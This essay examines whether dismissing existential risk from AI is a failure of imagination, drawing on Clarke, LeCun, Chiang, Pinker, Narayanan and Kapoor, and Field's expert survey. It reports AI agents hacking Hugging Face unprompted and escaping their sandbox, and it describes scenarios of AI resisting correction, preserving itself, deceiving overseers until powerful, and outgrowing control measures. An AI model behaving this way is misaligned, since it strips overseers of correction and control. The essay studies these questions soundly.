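# Is Dismissing an Existential Risk a Failure of Imagination?

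## The charge of failed imagination and its origins

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Philosophers such as Toby Ord use the term to cover an unrecoverable dystopia or a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, but Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that people mostly mean extinction in public argument. The usual candidates include asteroid impacts, pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI). Critics often tell people who warn of these risks that their scenario is absurd or belongs in science fiction, and the reply is often that the critic has failed to imagine it. Whether that is a good reply is a question about reasoning, and it arises for asteroids as much as for AI.

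In early 2015, when Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were warning that AI might wipe out the human race, a reporter raised the subject with Andrew Ng, who was building AI systems at the Chinese search company Baidu. Ng likened keeping AI from becoming evil to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars" and said he was leaving both alone for the same reason (the interview is preserved as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*). He also said that the future was too uncertain for such concerns to mean much. Eight years later, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of objections to AI risk, answered that "A lack of imagination cannot be a prerequisite for ignoring long-term risks".

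They answered the Mars comparison itself differently, by quoting an earlier writer. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas huge resources already go into making AI more capable, so a fairer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there. Unlike the remark about imagination, which is about Ng himself, this answer makes claims about the world that he could check.

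The charge is that someone dismisses a risk only because they have failed to imagine how it could happen. It is therefore false if the critic has another reason to doubt the risk, even if they have no picture of the catastrophe. A critic with no other reason is relying on an argument from incredulity, inferring that something is false because they find it hard to believe or picture. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reject one such inference when they write that the difficulty of imagining a very fast jump to superhuman AI does not make it less plausible.

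This is a dispute about evidence, and probability makes it easier to state. The prior is the probability one gives a claim before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior, expressed as odds, by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 warnings are true, so each has a 10% prior probability of being true, or odds of 1:9. Experts laugh at 30% of the true warnings and 60% of the false ones, so they laugh at 30 true warnings and 540 false ones. A warning they laugh at therefore has a 30 in 570 chance of being true, or about 5%. The likelihood ratio is one half, which halves the odds to 1:18. If experts laughed equally often at true and false warnings, the ratio would be 1 and their laughter would not change the 10% probability.

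"I cannot picture it" works the same way. Its weight as evidence depends on how often people fail to picture true things compared with false ones, and nobody can tell that from the feeling alone. Ridicule is real evidence in the example, but it still leaves a chance of about one in nineteen, and few people would accept those odds of human extinction.

### Clarke's two kinds of failure

The British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke gave the phrase "failure of imagination" a definite meaning in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*, which grew out of essays he had begun in 1958, according to the Clarke Foundation's *Arthur C Clarke*. In the book's two *Hazards of Prophecy* chapters, Clarke (1962) collected confident statements by competent people that something could not be done, and sorted the errors into failures of nerve and failures of imagination.

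A failure of nerve occurs when a forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see where they lead. Clarke's best-known case is Simon Newcomb, the American astronomer who argued, at about the time the Wright brothers were putting an engine on wings, that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry a man long distances through the air. The basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. Newcomb allowed that some wholly new discovery, such as a way of neutralising gravity, might make flight practical, so Clarke says one cannot accuse him of lacking imagination.

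Clarke considers a failure of imagination the less blameworthy error. The forecaster handles the available facts correctly, but vital facts are still undiscovered and he does not admit that they might exist. Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to reveal the structure of the atom, mocked people who predicted that humanity would one day harness its energy. He died in 1937, and five years later physicists in Chicago started the first chain reaction. He had not allowed for a nuclear reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start, as the fission of uranium does.

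Only Rutherford's error fits the charge of failed imagination. The means of building an aeroplane were already available to Newcomb, and he needed to learn some aerodynamics. Urging him to imagine harder would have been useless. Rutherford knew of no way to do what he dismissed, and he took that as proof that there was none.

Clarke's version is narrower than the charge people now make in his words. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that we could never know the chemical structure of the heavenly bodies, and the spectroscope later proved him wrong. Clarke doesn't blame Comte for failing to foresee the spectroscope, because no one could have imagined it. Comte's mistake was to say "never", and someone who says "I see no way for this to happen, and I think it unlikely" has not made that mistake.

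Clarke's cases are also weaker evidence about catastrophes than they seem. He chose predictions of impossibility that events had refuted and did not count the ones that held up. His subject was inventions, and he concluded from what he called failures of nerve that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough. Rocket engineers wanted to reach the Moon and kept trying, but hardly anyone wants extinction. A disaster has to come about by accident, through malice, or as a side effect of something people do want, and Clarke's examples are little help in estimating how often that happens.

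Clarke later used the phrase more loosely himself. In a talk on life in the year 2001, he applied it to the chief engineer of the British post office, who saw no need for the telephone in England because the country had plenty of messenger boys. The engineer lacked no vital fact, since the telephone already existed, but he could not picture everything that would follow from it. This looser sense is closer to how people use the phrase about AI. Others carried the idea into national security. The economist Thomas Schelling warned in 1962 against confusing the unfamiliar with the improbable, and in 2004 the 9/11 Commission named imagination first among the failures that the attacks had revealed.

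### Ridicule, then and now

In an earlier survey, also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) gathered several dozen examples of derision of AI risk, including "comical", "technopanic" and "nerd Apocalypse". These examples are good evidence of the sceptics' tone but weaker evidence that they are wrong, because both surveys start from the assumption that the sceptics are making a mistake and set out to classify and explain it.

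Ng joked about Mars after arguing to his interviewer that there was no realistic path from the software of the day to anything that could turn evil, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he repeated the comparison on stage in San Francisco in March 2016, while granting that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about.

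Ten years on he is no more worried, but his stated reason is now the motives of the people giving the warnings rather than how far off the danger is. In *Why there will be no AI jobpocalypse* (2026), his letter of 8 May in The Batch, he says that the leading AI laboratories have a strong incentive to make their technology sound powerful, and that at their most extreme they promote "science-fiction scenarios" of AI taking over and causing extinction. In 2015 he had named the loss of jobs to intelligent machines as a bigger worry, but in the 2026 letter he dismisses mass unemployment as well.

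Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both since voiced fears about what they helped to build. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the idea that AI poses a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" in Paris in June 2023. He accepted that machines would eventually outsmart people, but argued that people who fear a takeover project human nature onto machines, that the machines will sit in a data centre with an off switch, and that if a design proves unsafe "you just don't build it".

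LeCun's position has not softened. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), published on 1 October 2026, reports that he also considers Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, "deluded". In July, agents built by OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on their own initiative. According to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026), LeCun said that the agents had done what their makers asked and that the sealed environment meant to hold them was full of holes. He called such accidents entirely preventable. His explanation may be wrong, but it shows that he has at least considered how this particular failure happened.

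People are still making the charge in 2026, though often in an altered form. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. After his departure, Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* drew on Günther Anders, a philosopher who wrote after Hiroshima about a "Promethean gap" between what human beings can make and what they can take in. The essay observes that nuclear war has its mushroom clouds, while loss of control over a superintelligence is described in terms of probabilities and model behaviour, which makes it harder to grasp. But Anders's gap is between knowing and feeling. It affects people who already accept that the danger is real, so it cannot explain why anyone would judge the danger unreal. The essay then retreats from this explanation and suggests that the trouble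 may be a clash between two ways of imagining the end.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a more pointed accusation in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He tells Pinker, a psychologist, that at each generation of OpenAI's GPT models, Pinker seems to have found it implausible that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. In Clarke's terms, Alexander is accusing Pinker of a failure of nerve, because Pinker allegedly refused to extend a documented trend.

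### Four things a dismissal may mean

Calling a risk "ridiculous" or "science fiction" can mean at least four things: that the event is impossible, that it is improbable, that it does not deserve attention now, or that the person warning of it is not credible. The charge of failed imagination fits some of these claims much better than others.

Clarke's warning applies most directly to claims of impossibility, and even these tend to be narrower than they sound. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun again called an AI takeover science fiction. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he argued that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and rule humanity. Taken strictly, this argument rules out only a sudden takeover. He would have to address a slow loss of control separately.

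Calling a catastrophe improbable is a more modest claim, and harder to attribute to a failure of imagination. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told the newspaper *El País* in 2024 that the destruction of humanity by AI was "very unlikely and speculative", in an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote. Her reason was that she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. Many dispute this, but to say it she had to think about how such a system would behave. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, is closer still to those who warn of the risk. He thought Coxon was wrong about timing and exaggerated, but found Coxon's account of the laboratories disconcerting and plausible, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*.

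Ng's 2015 remark is one of the claims about attention. He granted that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and even described people dying on a polluted Mars, but he said he did not know how to work productively on either problem. A lack of imagination does not explain that position well. The better objection is that such judgements go out of date. Part of Ng's evidence was about the software of 2015, when translation programs had been trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated far worse than people.

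Some critics add that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Swoboda and colleagues examined one version of this argument, that such talk fuels hype and investment, and found no evidence that it does. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT attracted the investment and concern about extinction came afterward.

Doubts about the credibility of people who warn of a catastrophe do not change how likely it is. Ng's 2026 letter mostly raises doubts of this kind, as does Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which argues that the real counter-argument concerns the framing of the debate and has little to do with probabilities. If a company profits when its product sounds fearsome, its testimony about the danger deserves less trust, but an argument that anyone can check does not depend on who makes it. The suspicion of a sales pitch also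 does not fit everyone who gives warnings. Hinton, for example, resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers.

People also make the charge against those who warn of existential risks. In Paris in 2023, LeCun attributed anxiety about AI to people's difficulty in imagining how a technology that does not yet exist could be safe. He compared this to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one.

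## What the charge claims, and which parts of it are valid

LeCun and the people he was answering each accused the other side of failing to imagine something, so the accusation alone doesn't show who is right. Its force depends on what the accuser concludes from it. People use the phrase "failure of imagination" for at least three arguments: a reply to the critic, a diagnosis of the critic, and an argument that the danger is real. One sentence can suggest all three, so it helps to write them out separately.

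The reply:

1. The critic's only ground for rejecting the risk is that they cannot imagine how it would happen.
2. With a risk of this kind, being unable to imagine it is weak evidence that it is unreal.
3. Weak evidence does not justify rejecting the risk.
4. So the critic has not justified their rejection.

The diagnosis:

1. The critic disbelieves in the risk because their imagination is limited.
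2. So the critic is wrong.

The argument for danger:

1. Critics cannot imagine the risk.
2. So the risk is likely.

### What the reply achieves

The reply is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are, but its premises may be false. Premise 1 is about one person's reasons, so the accuser needs evidence of what that person knows and has considered. Premise 2 is truer in some cases than in others, because an inability to picture something is stronger evidence when it comes from an expert who has looked hard. Whether premise 3 is true depends on what the critic means by rejecting the risk. A critic who wants a government to spend nothing on preventing human extinction needs better evidence than one who only thinks extinction is improbable.

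Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion concerns the critic's justification, not the size of the risk. Philosophers call this kind of objection undercutting, because it shows that a reason does not support its conclusion. A rebutting objection gives a reason to think the conclusion is false. John Pollock, who drew the distinction, used the example of an object that looks red. Someone who learns that red lamps are shining on it loses their reason for thinking it is red, since it would look red under those lamps anyway, but it may still be red. Finding that it looks white in daylight would be a rebuttal.

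Suppose a critic would have put the chance of some catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, but cut this to 1 in 10,000 because they could not picture it. If the reply shows that their failure to picture it is worthless as evidence, they should go back to 1 in 1,000. Raising the estimate to 1 in 10 would take evidence of the danger, which the reply doesn't provide and which the critic was probably asking for in the first place. A 1 in 1,000 chance may be high enough to matter when everyone's life is at stake, but that argument rests on the stakes and applies equally to a critic who can picture the catastrophe.

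### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Even if critics dismiss a risk because their imagination is limited, it doesn't follow that they are wrong. That would follow only if limited imagination always produced false beliefs, but it also produces many true ones. Someone who can't imagine a dragon, for example, is still right that dragons don't exist. Judging a belief true or false merely by its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

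C. S. Lewis attacked this way of arguing in a 1940s essay. In a passage reprinted by Futility Closet (2023), he wrote that you must show that a man is wrong "before you start explaining why he is ...". He called skipping the first step Bulverism, after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver. In the story, which Worldview Bulletin quotes, the five-year-old Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Bulver concludes that one can win arguments without refuting anybody. The father's claim is a theorem, so it is true even though his wife may have been right about why he was so keen to press it.

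Lewis thought you could examine other people's motives, but only after showing that they were wrong. If you suspect that a man's cheerful account of his bank balance is wishful thinking, you have to check the sum first, and it is worth asking what led him to make a mistake only if you find one. Lewis also saw that people who skip this step flatter themselves. In lines that a reader quotes under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), he says that all beliefs have causes and that a reason is a special kind of cause. The Bulverist credits himself with reasons and his opponent with mere causes. Someone who blames a critic's doubts on a poor imagination should therefore expect others to blame his own fears on too much science fiction.

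Still, the origin of a belief sometimes matters. Philosophers who write about "debunking arguments" try to work out when learning the cause of a belief should lower our confidence in it. The general form of these arguments, set out in Guy Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), is that some process explains why a person holds a belief but does not track the truth, so the person is not justified in holding it. Richard Joyce, in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), imagined a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Someone who learns that their belief comes entirely from such a pill should stop relying on it until they have looked the battle up, even though the belief is true.

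So the diagnosis has some force if the critic would disbelieve in the risk whether or not it were real. But this shows only that the disbelief is unsupported, and the critic may still be right that the risk isn't real. With this condition added, the diagnosis amounts to the same thing as the reply, and the accuser again needs evidence that the critic has no other ground for disbelief.

This test needs care with rare events. Someone who holds one ticket in a lottery of a million sensibly expects to lose, because of the odds, and would expect to lose even if the ticket were the winner. Similarly, a person who knows only how rarely large asteroids strike the Earth will expect no impact this year, even if one is on its way. The accuser therefore has to show that the critic would be just as dismissive of a danger that the available evidence made probable, not merely of one that was real.

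### Why disbelief does not make a danger likely

Few people state the argument for danger outright. They tend to imply it by listing pioneers whom their contemporaries ridiculed and then mentioning a warning that people are ridiculing now. Such lists leave out everyone who deserved the ridicule. The astronomer Carl Sagan answered them by writing that people laughed at Columbus, at the steamboat builder Robert Fulton and at the Wright brothers, "But they also laughed at Bozo the clown." Today in Science History's *Bozo Quotes* traces the remark to his book *Broca's Brain*.

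Incredulity is evidence of a danger only if people are more likely to dismiss real dangers than unreal ones. The experts in the invented example laughed at false warnings twice as often as at true ones. If they had instead laughed at true warnings twice as often as at false ones, their laughter would double the odds that a warning was true, raising a 10% chance to about 18%. The charge of failed imagination gives no reason to think that the people who dismiss a particular risk have that kind of record.

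A related but more respectable argument is that nobody guards against a danger nobody can imagine, so it is more likely to do harm if it exists. The 9/11 Commission's complaint about imagination was of this kind, since the plot had been real and the defences had not been ready. But the argument presupposes the danger, so it cannot be used to show that the danger exists. It is a reason to look for dangers one may have missed, though any danger found this way still needs its own evidence.

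### What would refute the charge

Some accusers leave the critic no way to answer. They say that a critic who does not describe how the catastrophe might unfold cannot imagine it, but if the critic does describe it and explains where they expect it to fail, the accusers say the critic cannot imagine how it could happen anyway. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) made a similar complaint in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He wrote that if you suggest to people who predict an AI catastrophe that humans would never give an AI so much autonomy, they will tell you that you have misunderstood and that the idea of an off button doesn't apply.

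Objecting and staying silent cannot both be evidence that a critic has merely failed to imagine the danger. Suppose an accuser thinks there is a 40% chance that this is true of a critic, and that the critic is equally likely to offer a detailed objection or none. If hearing an objection would raise the 40% to 60%, hearing none must lower it to 20%, because the two results must average 40%. An accuser who would raise the figure in either case has made an arithmetic error or had already decided before the critic responded.

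The problem is harder with superintelligence, meaning an AI that far surpasses human thinking. A weak chess player can reasonably expect to lose to a grandmaster without being able to say how, and someone who expects to lose control of a superintelligence may be reasoning in the same way. That can be a fair inference if we grant that the AI would be so superior. But it doesn't show that the critic has failed to imagine something, because the accuser can't describe the decisive move either. The dispute is then about whether such a system will exist, when, and with what powers, and people can argue about that with evidence. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, for instance, gives a range of two to ten years for AI to enter a loop of improving itself that would make its critics' assurances moot, a forecast that could turn out to be wrong.

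A critic can refute the charge by describing the feared route in terms its proponents would accept, saying which step seems likely to fail and why, and naming evidence that would change the critic's mind. Swoboda and colleagues describe one such route. In it, people cannot specify exactly what they want an AI to do, just as King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold without thinking about his food. Whatever its final goal, the AI will probably find it useful to preserve itself and acquire resources. It may improve its own abilities until they far exceed ours, it will resist our attempts to correct it, and we will then be unable to stop it.

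A critic who says, "I accept that goals are hard to specify, but I expect improvement to be slow enough for people to notice and correct the errors," has disproved the charge, even if they are wrong about the speed. The accuser might respond that the critic can recite the argument without taking it in. That may be true, but it is a new charge, that the critic doesn't feel how serious the danger is, and the accuser can't support it by pointing to steps the critic has just set out correctly.

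### Projection: the same charge against those who warn

People accuse both doubters and worriers of holding their view of a risk only because their imagination is limited. If that accusation were enough to show that someone is wrong, both sides would be wrong about the same risk, which is impossible.

Chiang begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI built to pick strawberries. As it redesigns itself to pick more of them, it decides to destroy civilisation and cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang observes that most people find this absurd, but that a surprising number of technologists think it illustrates a real danger. He thinks this is because they already work for companies that behave this way. Start-ups try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors until they have a monopoly. The strawberry-picker also lacks what he calls insight, the ability to step back and ask whether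 what one is doing is a good idea. He says that nearly every adult has insight but corporations do not, because the market does not reward their managers for using it.

He considers whether the fear is a ploy to distract people from what the technology companies are doing, and decides that it is probably sincere. That does not mean the threat is real. He says the fear reflects "the inability of technologists to conceive of moderation as a virtue". This directs the charge of failed imagination at people who fear the threat instead of those who dismiss it. Steven Pinker had made a similar accusation in his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), saying that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

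These accusations fail as diagnoses for the reason Lewis gave. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made the same point against Chiang in the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He showed that one can invent a story about projection for any belief. In his mock example, physicists believe in black holes because superstar physicists suck up university money that should have gone to the humanities, yet black holes exist. If such stories are as easy to tell about true beliefs as about false ones, they are not evidence either way. The mistake can be serious in psychiatry. Amateur therapists hear a patient say that her husband hates their children, decide that she is projecting her own hatred, and are then shocked to learn that he is abusing them.

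Slate Star Codex also disputes Chiang's explanation for the fear. The theory came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and scientists and philosophers endorsed it before the technology billionaires did. This weakens the claim that life in a start-up explains the fear, though Chiang could still say it explains why the fear became so popular in Silicon Valley.

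Chiang's charge might work better as a reply, because technologists' expectation of a ruthless AI would be unsupported if their only reason for it were that they cannot conceive of any other kind. But they have another reason, the argument about useful intermediate goals. According to Swoboda and colleagues, an AI with almost any aim would have a use for self-preservation and resources, because an AI that ceases to exist cannot achieve its aim. This argument doesn't assume that the AI is like an alpha male. It even uses Pinker's own premise, from the same Edge answer, that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal and that the goals come from elsewhere. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote, but a machine whose only goal is strawberries may still have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

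This answers one part of Pinker's case, but he also made objections that do not depend on anybody's psychology. In 2015 he argued that AI was progressing so slowly that people would have plenty of time to learn from each small step, a claim that has held up poorly. In a 2018 interview with Quillette, he called "general AI" probably incoherent, arguing that intelligence can be defined only relative to goals and the knowledge needed to reach them. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that the comparison with humans might mislead because the impulse to dominate grew out of a survival instinct that evolution produced, and AI did not have to evolve. This is a much better objection than calling the fear a projection, because it identifies a difference between people and machines that might matter. It does not refute the argument about intermediate goals, which relies on planning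 rather than instinct.

Chiang, too, has an argument about AI itself, which is that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it might as well be a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time on theorems nobody else can understand. Alexander did not address this in his post, and when a reader complained that he had avoided the substance, he said he would answer an argument of that kind when Chiang made one. Another reader replied that if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, only someone who lacked imagination would think most of them safe, which again directed the charge at people who dismiss the risk. If Chiang is right, his point undercuts confident predictions that the machine will be harmless as much as confident predictions that it will be ruthless.

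Neither man quite infers that AI will be gentle from the worriers' inability to imagine a gentle one. Pinker comes closest when he suggests that AI might develop "along female lines", solving problems without any wish to dominate. Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, presents this as "equally possible". Pointing out an overlooked possibility is useful, but if the two outcomes were equally probable, the chance of a domineering AI would be one half.

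### Overlooked safeguards

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reversed the charge, directing it at people who warn of existential risk. Their version is easier to check because it concerns what those people leave out of their scenarios. Their Knight Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, makes the charge implicitly. It says that discussions of control concentrate on a few narrow approaches, chiefly giving AI the right values and having a human approve every decision, and pass over the many methods in between. Engineers already use audits, continuous monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and the rule of least privilege, which gives each program only the access it needs for its task.

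They apply this to a scenario similar to Musk's strawberry-picker, in which an AI turns the world's resources into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a system would have to prove itself on smaller jobs long before anyone gave it power over anything important. A robot that took "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible" literally might run red lights or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system might also behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on, using AI to help detect it.

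This would fail like the others if it were offered as a diagnosis ("they are afraid because they have not thought of safeguards, so there is nothing to fear"). Even as a reply, it needs the premise that the people who warn have not considered such controls, which is untrue of at least some of them. In its response, the AI Futures Project agrees that control is an important part of any safety plan, and points out that a mediocre control system helps humanity to survive in its own published scenario. It expects the controls to work while AI is near human level and to fail later. It borrows a comparison with computer security, where a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals but not from the Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service.

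But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly a rebuttal. It gives reasons to think catastrophe is improbable, and those reasons would count even if everyone worried about it had already thought of them. Much of the argument depends on their stated condition that control is far easier if AI does not become meaningfully more capable than people who use AI themselves. They expect this condition to hold, and they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason to put the limit at human level. It says a similar argument in 1980 would have put the limit of forecasting at the skill of professional pundits, whom specially selected amateurs later surpassed.

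The two sides also disagree about whether organisations test their systems as patiently as the paperclip example assumes. The AI Futures Project replies that the most reckless users set the pace, and cites an untested update to the chatbot Grok, after which it called itself "MechaHitler". Its owners briefly took it down, and millions of people kept using it after it returned. This is good evidence that companies will release a system that has not earned trust, but weaker evidence that anyone would put such a system in charge of something many lives depend on, which is the case Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

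A year later they extended the point from safeguards to adaptation in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to Thompson (2026). Thompson's May essay, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, had asked whether AI was normal and concluded that its dangers called for extraordinary government action. They replied that people underrate resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Nobody restricted access to computers when computer worms began to spread across the internet. Instead, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved their software and learned to repair it faster. Tools that find vulnerabilities far better than any unaided human have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them well.

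The essay concedes that worms upset the balance between attack and defence for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and that the transition to AI is unlikely to be smooth by default. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and the American government has been slow to invest in protecting them. The argument is also about people who misuse AI, so it bears only indirectly on an AI that escapes control. And because this kind of adaptation depends on surviving the early failures, the history is a good reason to expect recovery from cyberattacks but a weaker reason to dismiss a catastrophe that would leave nobody to learn from it.

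In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not see it as "necessary or useful to envision a world further ahead" than the one they have described, in which AI is much more advanced than today. This looks like the failure of imagination that people who warn of existential risk complain about, but Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons for it. They reject the idea of a sudden leap in AI's abilities, and they think trying to foresee what comes later would be as futile as predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The AI Futures Project answers that some precautions are worth taking even against a crisis that is decades away, and that doctors now wish their predecessors had used antibiotics more sparingly. This is an objection to where Narayanan and Kapoor chose to stop, and it would be just as strong if they had pictured the later world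 in detail.

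## Whether people who dismiss the risk have failed to consider it

The charge of failed imagination is partly a claim about what doubters know. It is hard to measure how well someone pictures a catastrophe, so researchers have studied whether doubters know the arguments for existential risk, and whether learning them changes their views. Most of this research is about AI. Some doubters know very little about the arguments they reject, while others can summarise them much as supporters would.

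### What AI researchers have heard of

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people and got 111 responses. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Most of the people he invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 professional contacts, and safety researchers from ERA:AI, the Cambridge fellowship where he did the project.

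Respondents rated their knowledge of four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the argument that self-preservation and resources are useful intermediate goals for almost any AI. Someone who has never heard this argument is missing a main step in the case for AI risk. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it.

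The equivalent figure was 33% for the alignment problem (how to make AI reliably pursue human values) and 58% for scalable oversight (how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors). It was 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should aim at what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Only 2% knew so little about logistic regression, a basic statistical method.

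Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but that doesn't fit his own figures. If 63% had at most heard of it, the other 37% knew at least a little about it. The 21% are the experts who said they knew the idea "well" or "fairly well".

Respondents also said how far they agreed with nine statements, which he based on 42 interviews with AI experts about existential risk. The answers fell into two clusters of views, which he calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

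The people who saw AI as a tool tended to know less about safety research. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises. This is close to the charge that sceptics have failed to imagine the risk, but familiarity with research can be measured.

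But his evidence for it is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. Differences in familiarity therefore account for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

Even this may depend on very few people. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, and every average Field reports for them is a multiple of one seventh, so there seem to have been seven of them. Most came from the one fellowship. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, against 3.27 for academics. If they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else did, which is a guess, those seven people would account for more than half of the correlation.

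The correlation also doesn't show whether reading the safety literature makes people worry. People who already worry may be more likely to read it, while someone who finds the basic idea implausible is unlikely to go on and learn the terminology. Joining a community that works on AI safety may also give people both the vocabulary and the worry. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning, especially its harder concepts. If unfamiliarity with safety research discredits the doubters, a doubter could equally object that the worriers don't understand how AI works.

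People can also consider an idea without knowing the term for it. Although most respondents barely knew the phrase "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. The academics' average agreement was 3.35, not far below the safety researchers' 3.71. Many of them had evidently come across the idea elsewhere or worked it out for themselves.

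People can also think a risk is overstated without dismissing it. In the survey, 43% thought catastrophic risks from AI were overstated, but 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

The written comments suggest what some doubters had in mind. Asked for the main misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the belief that AIs will develop consciousness and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. The argument from instrumental convergence doesn't require consciousness, so this respondent may have failed to consider the risk, or may only have been describing what the public believes. That criticism fits others poorly. One gave a reason, good or not, for doubting a forecast. This respondent objected that a trend can't be extended forever, since Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, would eventually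 require transistors smaller than the smallest meaningful length in physics.

Field thinks people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply to his survey. If so, more AI researchers are probably unfamiliar with the arguments than his figures suggest. The survey is good evidence that many of them don't know the technical case for the risk, but it doesn't show that this is why they doubt the risk.

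### A few minutes of reading

If people are sceptical because they don't know the arguments, hearing the arguments should make them less sceptical. Scott Alexander tried to measure this in 2016 with the *AI Persuasion Experiment* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He was planning a persuasive essay on AI risk and wanted to know whether an existing one was better. He asked his readers to read an essay and answer questions about it, and assigned them to one of two versions by surname. He particularly wanted people who thought the subject was stupid to take part.

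The readers who commented had pictured the scenario in some detail and still disagreed about whether it was plausible. One said the essay had not bridged the gap between its assumptions and his own, because he couldn't regard a machine intent on turning the universe into paperclips as intelligent at all. Another objected that an AI that knows about manufacturing would have to realise that it could steal money, hack into other factories and manipulate people, and then do all this before anyone noticed. Other readers answered that its owners would want an AI with general abilities, since they already have experts who can make paperclips in the usual way. The objector replied that nobody would build such an AI and then give it one narrow task.

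Field's survey also included a more formal experiment, in which he randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. In one, Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, explained why AI might not do what we want. Another was the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies in general, and a third was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Respondents then rated the nine statements again.

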